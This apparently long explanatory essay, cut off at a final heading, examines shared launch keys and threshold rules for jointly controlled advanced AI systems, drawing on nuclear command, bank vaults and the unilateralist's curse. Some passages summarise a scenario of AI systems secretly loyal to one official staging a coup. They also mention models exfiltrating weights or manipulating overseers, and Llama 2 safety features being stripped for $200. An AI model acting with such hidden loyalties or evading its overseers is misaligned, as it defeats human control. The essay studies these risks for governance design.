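# Shared launch keys for powerful technology, and trust between the rivals who would hold them

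## What joint launch authority is and when the question arises

Joint launch authority means that nobody can start or use a powerful technology unless several parties agree. Banks use a small version of it for their vaults, and the US Air Force has built some of the same mechanisms into its nuclear missiles. In the past few years, AI developers and governments have begun to try partial versions on advanced AI systems.

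Suppose five parties, A to E, each a company or a state, have built an AI system together. Each paid for part of the work and wants the benefits. None of them wants any of the others to start the system alone, because a party acting alone might turn it against the rest or be wrong about whether it is safe. They mostly have to guard the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model.

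The case is invented, but it resembles a real proposal. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a pilot project in which allied states and companies would jointly acquire a world-leading computing cluster and train a frontier model on it, with security strong enough to resist espionage by states. The paper adds that participants may want copies of the weights, partly because running the model at several sites could be quicker and more efficient. If A to E each held a full copy, any of them could start the system alone, whatever they had signed beforehand.

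### Keys, thresholds and vetoes

Launch authority is the power to start or use a technology, for example by beginning a training run, unlocking or deploying a model, or firing a weapon. A key holder is a person, firm or state whose consent the arrangement can require. The same party often has both roles, but they can be separate, as with the American Minuteman missile.

Only the president could authorise a Minuteman launch, according to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*. Once the order came, two officers in an underground control centre checked that it was authentic, took two keys from a safe and turned them in unison at switches 12 feet apart, too far for one person to work both. The missiles could not launch until a second vote arrived from another control centre or an airborne command post. In *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force account of the same system,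 Wiese writes that it is meant to ensure both "positive control", which means that the force can launch when the president orders it despite any obstacle, and "nuclear surety", which means that nobody can launch without that order.

So a Minuteman launch requires several people to carry out one decision. The officers' keys guard against a forged order or a rogue crew, but they don't give the officers a say in whether the war is wise. A to E want a more demanding arrangement, in which each of them judges whether the system should start and the lock is designed to make that judgment count.

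A bank vault is a familiar example. In the simplest arrangement, the door has two locks, the manager holds the key to one and the head teller the key to the other, and neither can get in alone. The FDIC's *Other Assets and Liabilities* (2018), a checklist for examiners at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, an American bank regulator, lists joint-custody controls on vault access among the safeguards to look for. The FDIC's *Internal Routine and Controls* (2004), a chapter of the agency's examination manual, explains that involving more than one person in a transaction makes fraud much less likely and lets one person's work serve as a check on the accuracy of another's. A to E have reason to worry about both dishonesty and honest mistakes.

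If the head teller is ill, nobody can open the two-lock vault. A k-of-n rule can prevent this by letting any k of the n key holders act together, but no fewer. The vault is 2-of-2. A to E might choose 3-of-5, so that any three of them can start the system but two cannot.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir gave the idea its standard form in *How to Share a Secret* (1979), using the example of a company that signs its cheques with a secret digital key. If every executive has a copy of the key, signing is convenient, but any one of them could steal from the company. Requiring every executive to take part is safe but delays payments. The usual compromise is to require three signatures, so a dishonest executive would need two accomplices.

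Ordinary locks can enforce such a rule, but it takes many of them. Shamir begins with an older puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when six or more of them are present. The smallest solution uses 462 locks, and each scientist carries 252 keys. For A to E under a 3-of-5 rule, the same method needs ten locks and six keys each. Each pair of parties has one lock that neither can open, and the other three parties hold its keys. Any two parties therefore lack the key to one lock, while any three can open every lock. Shamir's paper replaces the locks with arithmetic, so that each holder needs only one piece of data.

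A veto is the power of one holder, or of a blocking group, to prevent an action by withholding consent. Under a k-of-n rule, n − k + 1 holders can block. If A to E require all five keys, any one of them can keep the system off for ever. If they require four, two can block, and if they require three, three can. Shamir thought threshold rules well suited to "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests", but warned that giving every member a veto can paralyse the group. By choosing k and n, designers decide how large a majority can act and how large a minority can block it.

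### Starting is one thing and stopping another

All the keys so far are start keys, which contribute to permission to act. A stop key halts an action already under way. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who controls the pace of AI development, describes two practices that help to show the difference. Before a rocket launch, every station reports in turn, and any one of them can veto the start with a "no-go". On a Toyota production line, the stop key is a cord that any one worker can pull to stop the whole factory, and nobody may punish the worker for it.

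The two kinds need not follow the same rule. A to E could require four keys to start the system and let any one of them switch it off on the tenth day. They could also decide that one party acting alone should not always be able to stop it. Wiese describes such a choice in the missile force, where several control centres together can override one that tries to inhibit an authorised launch. The Air Force accepted a weaker stop because it also wanted to be sure that a lawful order would be carried out.

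A well-informed critic is not a key holder either. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and they find that different parties hold these, with no structure connecting them. AI companies build and make the decisions, while independent evaluators can examine and warn but cannot stop anything. If A to E invite an outside laboratory to test their system but remain free to ignore its findings, they have gained information without adding a key.

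### Why the question has come up for AI

Microsoft describes one two-party arrangement, a joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models. The two companies established the board's processes in 2021. They agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crosses one goes to the board for review before its first release. The companies have put GPT-4 and other models through this process.

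That gave each company some formal control over the other's releases, though the control may have been weaker in practice. Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet relaying an investigation by the *New Yorker*, reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Microsoft at first denied that GPT-4 was involved, but after the investigation appeared it confirmed that it had tested the model on its Bing search engine there. If the report is right, Microsoft could break the rule requiring the board's consent because nothing in the technology stopped it from running the model. A to E would want to know whether their own arrangement would technically prevent any of them from launching alone or would rely on a promise not to.

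Governments have recently begun to act as key holders of a kind. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small number of approved partners, according to *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". That is close to a second start key, although OpenAI could in principle have refused the request. Shortly before, an export-control order had led Anthropic, a rival developer, to withdraw its newest models, Mythos and Fable, which looks more like a stop key. There was no settled rule about who held these keys or when to use them, and Gold found companies unsure which agency was in charge, since the request came from the White House and the order from the Commerce Department.

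By the end of November 2026, the chief executive of one of these companies, Anthropic, was asking for a more regular process set by law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that it should slow down enough to proceed safely. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises the principles he outlined for a law. Under a clear procedure, the authorities could block the training, internal use or public release of a model that poses unacceptable risks. Developers would also wait some 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and the responsible agency could extend the wait. Such a law would give an outside authority a key to several actions, some of them long before public release.

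Developers complain that each of them can hold back only its own work. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes the company as making weighty safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". The company had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Rosenbacke and colleagues see the same pattern among countries, which can each slow themselves but not one another. Shared keys are one possible response. Neither the White House's approvals nor Amodei's proposed law goes as far as A to E would, because in both the government holds the extra key and competitors hold none over one another.

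### What "united" can mean

In most familiar examples, someone has authority over the key holders. A bank, for instance, decides who carries its vault keys. Scientific American's *How Cryptographic ‘Secret Sharing’ Can Keep Information Safe* explains Shamir's method with an old woman who wants to leave the contents of a safe to her five sons but distrusts all of them, so she gives each only a clue to the combination. The sons are in much the same position as A to E, except that their mother hands out the clues. Whether A to E have someone to fill that role depends on how the world around them is organised.

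The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for the case in which they do is "singleton", which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Its powers include the ability to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and to exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world government with independent space colonies within reach would not be a singleton, because it would not be supreme.

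Bostrom's definition of a singleton is deliberately wide and covers both good and terrible possibilities. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to threaten. It could even be a moral code. If the code tells its followers to favour other followers, and they can monitor and enforce compliance well enough, outsiders have a selfish reason to join and the code may spread to everyone. It then counts as the single agency if it is detailed enough to coordinate behaviour across the whole world. Bostrom also allows that advanced cultures might all arrive at the same basic values and form a singleton that way.

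A singleton need not be monolithic either. Bostrom says it could contain many kinds of independent agents with different goals, as a liberal democratic state does. In the EA Forum's entry on the term, humanity only has to behave "roughly like a coherent agent". According to LessWrong's *Singleton*, a singleton need not micromanage, though any variety it permits stays within strict limits.

This breadth is useful for Bostrom, who wants one term for every structure that can solve global coordination problems. But it obscures distinctions that matter to someone designing keys. Humanity is united in his sense if there is one agency at the top, regardless of how many people share in that agency's decisions or how far they agree. At least three different situations fit this description.

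A to E might have one will. They would then have the same aims and draw the same conclusions from the same evidence, like five copies of one machine or five parts of one mind. Bostrom's superintelligent machine comes closest to this. A dictatorship loosely resembles it, but a dictator's generals and engineers have their own aims.

Or they might share values but judge separately whether the system is safe. All five want it to start if it is safe and to stay off if it is not, but A reads the latest test as reassuring, B thinks the test was badly designed, and C has seen a result that the others have not. Bostrom's converged cultures could easily be in this position.

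In a third arrangement, the one closest to ordinary political life, people who still disagree share a government. A to E might be provinces of a world republic or companies under its laws. They want different things from the system, and some would use it at the others' expense, but the government can make rules and punish those who break them. Someone must still decide which government officials may give the order to start the system.

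Another case is that of open rivals with no common government, which Bostrom calls independent agencies at the top level. He expects arms races to be among the problems of such a world. If D breaks the agreement, A, B, C and E can protest, retaliate or start a system of their own, but they have no court or police to call on, and D knows this when it decides whether to join.

Actual groups of keyholders will often include some who share a government and some who don't. OpenAI and Anthropic compete hard, but both answer to American law, so Amodei can propose a statute to bind them. For dealings with China, he has to propose international coordination instead. If A, B and C were American firms and D and E Chinese ones, the firms from each country would share a government, but no common government would cover all five.

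### The questions for a designer

Anyone designing or judging an arrangement for A to E faces a series of questions. These are best taken in order, because an early answer can change a later question or make it pointless.

1. Do the parties need separate keys at all, given which of the four situations they are in?
2. If they do, which actions should the keys lock: the training run, access to the weights, the first release, or every use?
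3. How many of the five must agree to start the system, and how many to stop it?
4. How can anyone build a lock that A cannot open alone, when A may own the building and employ the engineers?
5. How did such arrangements fare when states shared control of weapons?
6. Would rivals take part, when each might gain by staying out or by cheating?
7. If they hesitate, what would each have to be able to check about the others before it could trust them with a key?

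## Would a united humanity need separate keys?

Only rivals seem to need separate keys. If A to E trusted one another and wanted the same things from their system, they could put one switch in one room and let whoever was on duty use it. On this view, a singleton would not need joint launch authority, because it would have got rid of the distrust that makes people want it.

This is right about rivalry, where D starts the system to use it against the others. But separate keys guard against three other dangers. D might start the system in the mistaken belief that it is safe. Someone might steal D's key, or trick or threaten D into using it. And a person who already runs part of the joint project might take over all of it.

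People who are not rivals can also face these dangers. In March 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 waited until the captain left the cockpit, locked the door and deliberately crashed the aircraft. The two men worked for the same airline under the same rules. Many aviation authorities responded by requiring two people in the cockpit at all times, as American rules already did. German airlines had dropped the practice by 2017, so people can come to think even a simple second-person rule isn't worth the trouble.

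The four dangers bear differently on the kinds of unity that A to E might have:

| Danger | One will | Shared values, separate judgement | Shared government, different aims | Open rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | Gone | Gone | Reduced by law | Present |
| Honest error | Present, but all five make the same one | Present | Present | Present |
| Theft, trickery or coercion | Present if someone can tamper with one of the five | Present | Present | Present |
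| Seizure from within | Present if tampering can change one party's aims | Present if someone's values change | Present | Present inside each party |

Separate keys are least useful to parties who share both values and judgement. If the parties are copies of one machine, a second copy's consent adds nothing to the first's judgement unless the copies differ, because someone has corrupted one of them or because they have seen different evidence. Parties who share values but judge separately can still do badly, even though they have no conflict of interest.

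### How people who agree can launch by mistake

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why. They consider a group in which every member cares only about the common good and can alone take some action that affects everybody. Each member estimates the action's value, with some error, and acts if the estimate is positive. Such a group will act too often, which they call the unilateralist's curse.

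Suppose that A to E all want their system to run only if it is safe, and that it is unsafe. Each of them examines it independently and has a 10% chance of wrongly approving it. If any one of them can start the system, it stays off only when all five judge correctly, which happens with probability 0.9^5, or about 59%. The chance of a wrong launch is therefore about 41%, roughly four times the 10% chance if just one of them made the decision.

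In general, let V* be the true value of the action, and let each agent see V* plus a random error whose cumulative distribution function is F. When V* is negative, an agent wrongly sees a positive value with probability p = 1 − F(−V*). The probability that at least one of N agents does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the 10% in the example corresponds to a true value of about −1.28. For a slightly less harmful action, with a true value of −1, the probability of a wrong launch reaches about 50% with four agents.

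Bostrom and his co-authors compare this with the winner's curse in auctions. The bidder who most overestimates an object's value tends to win it and so pays too much, even if the bidders are accurate on average. Likewise, when any one agent can act alone, the most optimistic estimate decides for everybody. This can happen even if the errors are symmetrical and no one is selfish or reckless, because the risk comes from the number of agents. They imagine twenty nations, each able to cool the planet by releasing aerosols. If the release would be harmful and each nation had an independent one-in-ten chance of misjudging it, at least one would go ahead 88% of the time.

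Bostrom and his co-authors also give historical cases. Many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have introduced wild rabbits, and in 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin did, expecting little harm. The rabbits ruined large areas of farmland. The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that a uranium bomb might be possible and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out he changed his mind, because the Germans might be working on one, and confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later thought he had overestimated the German threat. The paper leaves open whether his disclosure was a mistake, but the case shows how one person who revises an estimate can end a silence that others may have been keeping for the same reasons.

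### A vote can replace a lock if everyone obeys it

So far, none of this requires a physical key. If A to E agree to abide by a majority vote, the system starts wrongly only when at least three of them make the same mistake. If their errors are independent, the risk of that is below 1%. They could lower the risk further by pooling their evidence. In the normal model, acting on the average of their five estimates would lead to a wrong launch about 0.2% of the time.

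Other rules work even if the parties cannot talk to one another. Bostrom and colleagues describe one under which only the tallest person able to act may decide. This removes the curse by reducing the risk to that of a single judge, but it offers no protection if that person is wrong. Under another rule, each agent imagines a vote and acts only if a majority would approve.

A sufficiently rational agent could also correct for the curse on its own, by asking what the action is probably worth given that everyone else has declined to take it. In a version of the model where true values are normally distributed around zero, the best policy for two agents is to act only on estimates above 0.54 standard deviations. For four agents, the threshold is 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a reply on the LessWrong forum, uses this correction to object to treating the curse as a flaw in collective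 action that affects every kind of agent. The objection seems fair, but each agent would need to know roughly how many others there are and how accurate they are, and to know that they are making the same correction. Bostrom and his co-authors doubt that people could often do this.

So the case for a lock depends on whether everyone would obey a group decision. Bostrom and his co-authors suggest the motto "comply in action, defy in thought". This would be hard for D to follow, since D may sincerely believe that the other four have misread the tests and that people will die each day the system stays off. D has no selfish motive, and it is concern for others that makes waiting so hard. In a similar example, five nations can each carry out a geoengineering project. Four agree to abide by a vote, while the fifth wants to vote but means to go ahead whatever the result. Bostrom and his co-authors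 suggest that there may be reason to exclude the fifth nation from the vote, partly out of fairness and partly to encourage deference. Exclusion would not stop it from acting, but a lock might.

### A small test on a website

The website LessWrong, whose members often discuss such risks, has tested on itself a rule that lets any one keyholder launch. Its users mark 26 September as Petrov Day, because on that date in 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov reported a false alarm rather than an attack when his warning system showed five incoming American missiles. For Petrov Day in 2019 and 2020, the site's team sent selected users personal launch codes, any one of which could take the front page down for 24 hours.

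In 2019 there were 125 code holders, and the page stayed up. *Follow-Up to Petrov Day, 2019* (2019) reports that 102 logged-in users pressed the button and 18 submitted codes, but none of the 18 had been sent real ones. One genuine holder posted fake codes on Facebook as if they were his own, and two people copied and tried them. Another holder found his codes in his spam folder after the deadline, so somewhat fewer than 125 people actually resisted temptation.

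The following year the team more than doubled the number of holders, to 270, and the page went down. According to *Honoring Petrov Day on LessWrong, in 2020* (2020), Ben Pace, who ran the exercise, had told the holders by email that he trusted them not to use their codes. Someone other than the administrators then messaged one holder, Chris Leong, from an account called "petrov_day_admin_account". The sender claimed that he belonged to a group of 30 and that at least five of them had to enter their codes within half an hour to keep the site up. Leong entered his about seven minutes later.

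One good year and one bad year are weak evidence, because they are compatible with a wide range of risks. If each holder had one chance in a thousand of entering a code by mistake, the page would go down about 12% of the time with 125 holders and about 24% of the time with 270. In 2021, when 200 people on two sites held codes, neither site went down. The stakes were also low. Readers quoted Chris_Leong (2020), in *On Destroying the World*, as having assumed that with so many holders the page was almost certain to go down at some point, and he had taken the whole thing for a game.

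It also isn't quite a test of the unilateralist's curse. One commenter pointed out after the 2019 exercise that pressing the button did only harm, so there was no trade-off for honest people to misjudge. The commenter proposed adding one, with a $10,000 donation to charity if somebody took the site down. What happened in 2020 was a case of trickery. An outsider with no codes needed to fool only one of 270 holders, and each additional holder gave him another chance.

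A second key would have helped, but perhaps less than one might expect, because two holders who believe the same false message are not much safer than one. The message had also reached several other people, and one of them later wrote that he hadn't suspected a trick either, but had seen it too late.

### How states divide the authority to launch

A national government is the closest thing to a singleton that already has launch keys. It is the highest authority over its own arsenal, and the people who handle the weapons work for it. Yet the US Air Force has a two-person rule, under which nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its critical controls, and each of the two people must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong or unauthorised. The Air Force does not trust either of two Minuteman officers to act alone, even though they serve the same country and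 have passed the same screening.

The rule does not apply to the president, whose order needs nobody else's agreement. This is like the tallest-decides rule in discussions of the unilateralist's curse, except that the person who decides is chosen by election instead of height. This arrangement prevents hundreds of officers from each acting on their own judgement, but leaves the country exposed to one person's errors.

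In late 1973, when Richard Nixon was president, Major Harold Hering asked during his training as a Minuteman crewman how he could tell that a launch order "came from a sane president". The Air Force took him off the course. He found the answers unsatisfactory and asked for other duties, but the Air Force discharged him for failing to show "acceptable qualities of leadership". It told a board of inquiry that a launch officer did not need to know whether an order was lawful. Hering replied that he did need to know, "because I am a human being". He always maintained that he would have carried out a launch order, though a general involved in the case remembered him attaching conditions.

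The Air Force had a reason for its position, even if it treated Hering badly. If every crew could judge whether an order was wise, every crew would have a veto, and an enemy might hope that enough of them would use it. But under the Air Force's policy, a genuine order from a deranged president would pass every check.

Another weakness of sole authority is that an enemy can kill the president or cut the communications. American presidents dealt with this through pre-delegation, giving commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances. Dwight Eisenhower secretly issued such instructions in 1957. Daniel Ellsberg, then working on nuclear war plans, found that the commander in the Pacific lost contact with Washington for part of most days and had passed the same conditional authority down to officers who regularly lost contact with him. John F. Kennedy left the instructions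 in place, and Lyndon Johnson approved similar ones in 1964. The public had no official confirmation until 1998. Bill Clinton reportedly withdrew much of the delegated authority in about 1993, but how much remains today is secret.

Pre-delegation made it harder for an enemy to prevent retaliation by letting more people launch on their own judgement. The political scientist Peter Feaver told Congress in 2017 that it raised the risk of unauthorised use, or use by someone "confused in the fog of battle". It was meant to solve the problem of a key holder who cannot be reached, but it reintroduced the unilateralist's curse. Requiring two cut-off commanders to agree would have reduced the risk but added some delay.

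In India, only the Political Council of the Nuclear Command Authority can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, under arrangements the government announced in 2003. The prime minister chairs this council, and a separate Executive Council under the national security adviser gives advice and carries out the orders. The announcement did not include a voting rule, so outsiders cannot tell whether the other ministers hold keys of their own or only advise the prime minister. India has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, which makes a slower decision easier to accept.

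China requires two bodies to agree, the Communist Party's Politburo and the Central Military Commission. That looks like a 2-of-2 rule, but Xi Jinping heads both. If their members all defer to him, the second body's consent is weak evidence that the decision is good.

These cases show that unified governments see a need for more than one key holder at the launch console, but disagree about whether more than one leader should have to authorize a launch. The cases don't settle which arrangement is best, because no country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945 and there is very little to compare.

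### What separate keys cost

Every additional key takes time to turn. Minutes may matter to a missile force under attack. They usually wouldn't matter to A to E, but a delay of months could if the system were meant to contain an epidemic or counter another dangerous system already running.

Extra keys also make it easier to block a good action by mistake. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse works in reverse when any one member can stop an action. If the system is safe and useful, and each of the five has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly rejecting it, a rule requiring all five keys will keep it off 41% of the time. They give the United Nations Security Council as an example, since any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. Many of those vetoes reflect national interest, but some may come from members who believe the resolution would do harm. A singleton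 would have no rival states, but its key holders could still block useful actions through the same kind of misjudgment.

Adding keys gives almost no protection against a mistake that all the key holders share. The calculation that took the risk from 41% to under 1% assumed that the five parties erred independently. Suppose instead that they all rely on one safety test, which has a 5% chance of making an unsafe system look safe to all of them. The risk of a wrong launch will then not fall below 5%, however many keys they add. Extra keys may even increase the risk if each party checks less carefully because it expects the other four to check. A singleton could be especially prone to shared mistakes. If all of its experts had trained at the same institutions and used the same software, its many key holders would hold nearly the same opinion.

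A broader objection, which Bostrom and his co-authors raise themselves, is that unilateral action has often been good. Much of what people now regard as progress began with dissidents whom most of their contemporaries opposed. Bostrom and his co-authors cite Ellsberg, this time for leaking the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They concede that it is "not at all clear" that their principle would have improved history. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong post, builds on that concession.

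Bostrom and his co-authors have several answers. People may remember the unilateral acts that went well and forget those that went badly. Deference to authority may once have been so strong that a bias towards acting alone partly offset it. And the result of an imagined vote depends on who votes, since many outsiders might have supported Ellsberg.

For launch keys, another reply seems stronger than any of these. When dissidents of the past published or built something, other people could usually examine it and reject it if it was wrong. The objection is therefore a strong argument against requiring joint consent for research or speech, but a much weaker one against requiring it before the first use of a system that might be impossible to switch off.

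### What a united world would lack

Bostrom argues that a good singleton would avoid arms races, which are costly even when they don't end in war, and a race to colonise space that would burn up the resources there. It could stop one state or small group from using a decisive technological lead to harm everyone else. It could also steer evolution away from outcomes that nobody would want. If A to E lived in such a world, they would have no foreign competitor to worry about while they argued over their tests. They would lose less by waiting, so separate keys would have a smaller downside for a singleton than for anyone else.

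The main disadvantage of a singleton is that it might be bad from the start or become bad later. When one state among many adopts ruinous policies, other states may overtake it or intervene, its people can emigrate, and more successful societies offer a model for reform. A bad singleton would face none of these corrections. Bostrom adds that surveillance and other security technologies might let it suppress internal challenges and last forever. He suggests that a good singleton could protect itself by deliberately preserving different societies within it. Separate keys would do something similar on a smaller scale, by keeping inside the singleton some of the resistance that used to come from outside.

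*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, is about how someone might turn a unified authority to private ends. It starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders. These people's reluctance to obey illegal or immoral commands has been an important check on power. AI systems that could replace them would remove that check if they were loyal to one leader. If two machines that obeyed the same general could turn both Minuteman keys, the two-person rule would no longer stop that general from launching alone.

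Forethought also warns that AI systems might have secret loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else, and that a few people might gain exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. In one of the report's scenarios, the US government puts all advanced AI development into a single project in 2030 under a Dr Reeves. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and these make every later system secretly loyal to him. The armed forces test the systems, find nothing wrong and deploy them. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves sends combat robots to surround the White House.

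A second key on the final deployment would not have stopped Reeves, since the other key holder would have seen the same clean test results and agreed. He would have needed accomplices only if somebody else had held a key to earlier steps, such as changing how the project trained its systems. Forethought recommends security measures that hold even against a project's senior executives, and independent audits for secret loyalties. It wants several parties to have access to the best systems, and armed forces to buy from several suppliers so that no one person can direct enough military systems to stage a coup. It also recommends against a single centralised project unless other risks make one necessary.

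This reasoning relies on scenarios that assume abilities far beyond those of AI systems in 2025. Forethought said then that it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent system undetected. It also admits that a determined leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes. It expects some to be sturdier, including government oversight and terms of use that the technology itself enforces, because no leader could remove these alone. That is the important point for someone choosing between a voting rule and a lock, because a rule binds a leader only while other people can insist on it, and a coup is an attempt to stop them from doing so.

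### When a singleton could do without keys

A singleton could safely leave the system to one switch if mistakes were easy to correct. Suppose A to E can turn the system off on the second day and undo whatever it did on the first. Then an occasional wrong launch wastes a little of their time, and requiring several signatures might waste more. Bostrom and his co-authors note that the unilateralist's curse is milder for reversible actions, though somebody has to notice the harm in time to reverse it.

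Much more has to be true if a launch might be irreversible. Everyone able to start the system would have to follow the group's decision even when convinced it was wrong. The group would have to reach that decision by pooling its evidence or by counting really independent judgements. Outsiders would have to be unable to rob, trick or threaten whoever worked the switch, and the people and machines carrying out the decision would have to be loyal to the procedure rather than to a person. All this would have to hold for as long as the system existed, because there would be no other power to put things right if the singleton failed.

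Parties with one will and well-protected hardware might meet these conditions. Human beings probably could not, even if they shared all their values, unless they could verify one another's honesty and loyalty. Bostrom mentions reliable lie detection and improved surveillance among the technologies that might help a singleton to form. A singleton with these technologies could perhaps trust a single person at the switch. But it would then have to trust whoever ran the surveillance, so that job would need a second key.

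## Deciding which actions the keys should lock

In Forethought's coup scenario, Dr Reeves got his corrupted systems past the armed forces because nobody else held a key to the systems' training. A to E could repeat the mistake by putting five good locks on the release of their system but none on the earlier steps.

The keys could lock six kinds of action: buying or running chips, starting a large training run, decrypting the weights, deploying the system, changing its instructions and shutting it down.

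### Six places for a lock

A lock on chips would take effect earliest and block the most, because a party without chips can't train any large model, alone or with others. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that chips are also the easiest ingredient of AI to control. People can easily copy data, algorithms and finished models, but a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make, and usually a big data centre to house them. Governments can block sales of these chips. More speculatively, manufacturers could build in a licence that a regulator has to renew periodically, so that a chip slows down or stops when its licence expires, wherever it is.

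Some users will get around such a lock by smuggling chips or renting computing time abroad. Others won't need many chips. AlphaFold 2, which predicted the shapes of proteins better than people could, took about a hundredth as much computation as GPT-4. Sastry and colleagues worry that a later model of this kind could help someone identify a new pathogen.

A lock on large training runs can prevent a dangerous system from being built without restricting small users. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) argues that waiting until training ends may be too late, because a sufficiently powerful model might copy its own weights to outside computers or manipulate its overseers during training. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area.

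Someone has to decide how much computation a training run can use before it needs the keys. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, expect that many developers would then stay just under the limit, much as drivers keep close to the speed limit. The limit also goes out of date, because each year developers need less computation to reach a given level of ability. They may also learn to split one run among several small data centres, which are harder to find than a big one. Sastry and colleagues think that the most capable models will still need the most computation, as long as bigger runs keep producing better models. If so, a lock on training can hold back the most capable models, but it can't stop the abilities of earlier models from spreading.

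If A to E encrypt the finished weights and divide the key, none of them can run that model alone. But the lock can never cover a copy that A made before the encryption or while the system was running. A could also build another model, since its engineers remember how they trained this one. Even outsiders catch up fairly quickly. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) estimates that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed models by about three months in certain abilities and by more than six months in general. Without a further lock on chips or training, a lock on weights may protect A to E for months rather than years.

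A lock on public release alone would still let the developer use the finished system internally. Hastings-Woodhouse would require separate approval for internal use, since thieves could steal the model or staff could misuse it before any public release. She would also require approval whenever the project gives the system more access, for example to the internet. This seems right, because a key holder who agreed to let the system answer scientists' questions hasn't agreed to let it run their laboratory.

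D might wait until everyone has agreed to start the system and then change its instructions. Locking the instructions prevents this only if D has no copy of the weights, since D could otherwise retrain its copy in private, possibly for little money. Sastry and colleagues describe researchers who removed the safety features from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for $200, using a single chip. Critch and Krueger suggest protecting powerful systems from insiders too, by letting engineers experiment with a system without being able to read all of its code.

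A stop key shuts down only the machines it controls, so a stolen copy keeps running elsewhere. An incomplete shutdown can also be dangerous in itself. Critch and Krueger give the example of a pilot, who can normally take off safely but not when air traffic controllers around the world are on strike, so anyone who stops the controllers should also stop the pilots.

The locks that A to E need depend largely on how soon one of them could rebuild the system. If rebuilding it would take A ten years, a lock on the weights gives them most of the protection they need. If it would take six months, they also need a lock on training, and they will have to let one another see what is running in their data centres.

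### Many keys to start, few to stop

If A to E stop a safe system by mistake, they lose some time and can start it again, but if they start an unsafe one, they may not get another chance. It therefore makes sense to require many consents to start a system and few to stop it. Someone who notices a danger may also have no time to consult the other key holders before stopping the system.

Hastings-Woodhouse works out such a scheme for an imagined project in which the US government has taken control of AGI development. Any member of the technical staff, however junior, could halt a training run, but might have to justify the halt to the project's compliance and risk teams within an hour. If the threat seemed credible, the board and a senior official would hear of it within several more hours. The board would have the final say, so one person acting alone could delay the project only briefly.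 Continuing past certain checkpoints would require a supermajority of the board, and the staff would first have to present evidence that the next step was safe.

She admits that a saboteur could pose as a worried engineer. The project could limit staff to requesting a pause, but then a reviewer might take too long. The data centre would have no outside connection, so nobody could stop it remotely, and every halt, even one the president ordered, would go through a single designated person. The project would keep this person away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people, but every stop key would still fail if the person fell asleep or took a bribe.

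Making the system easy to stop becomes more dangerous once society depends on it. Suppose that it has run the five parties' hospitals and electricity grids for ten years, and that D can switch it off alone. D threatens to do so unless it gets twice its share of the profits. The others may find it cheaper to pay than to go a week without power, and D can make the same threat next year. They might refuse if D relies on the system as much as they do, but probably not if D has kept its old grid in working order.

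Critch and Krueger warn about this kind of abuse. They would give shutdown switches only to secure and trustworthy institutions, and would make the switches revocable. Revocation helps if someone steals D's key or D turns to blackmail. But whoever can revoke the key might also do so when D is right about a danger and the others don't want to hear it. Critch and Krueger also consider the problem an argument against building any AI system whose sudden shutdown would cause widespread harm.

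Abecassis and colleagues warn that countries that adopt American or Chinese AI could face worse service or a complete cut-off. According to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, two members of the US Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act 24 hours after Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, was reportedly telling American diplomats to play down talk of such a switch. A government that runs its ministries on American models may see the switch as a threat, even if Washington sees it as a safety device.

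Parties A to E could weaken D's threat and still keep quick stops. They might let any one party stop the system for a day, limit how often each party can do so, and require three parties to extend a stop. They could also keep a simpler system in reserve. These measures wouldn't fully solve the problem, because an outage in a real emergency would hurt people even if all five had agreed to it.

### Rivals with keys to each other's systems

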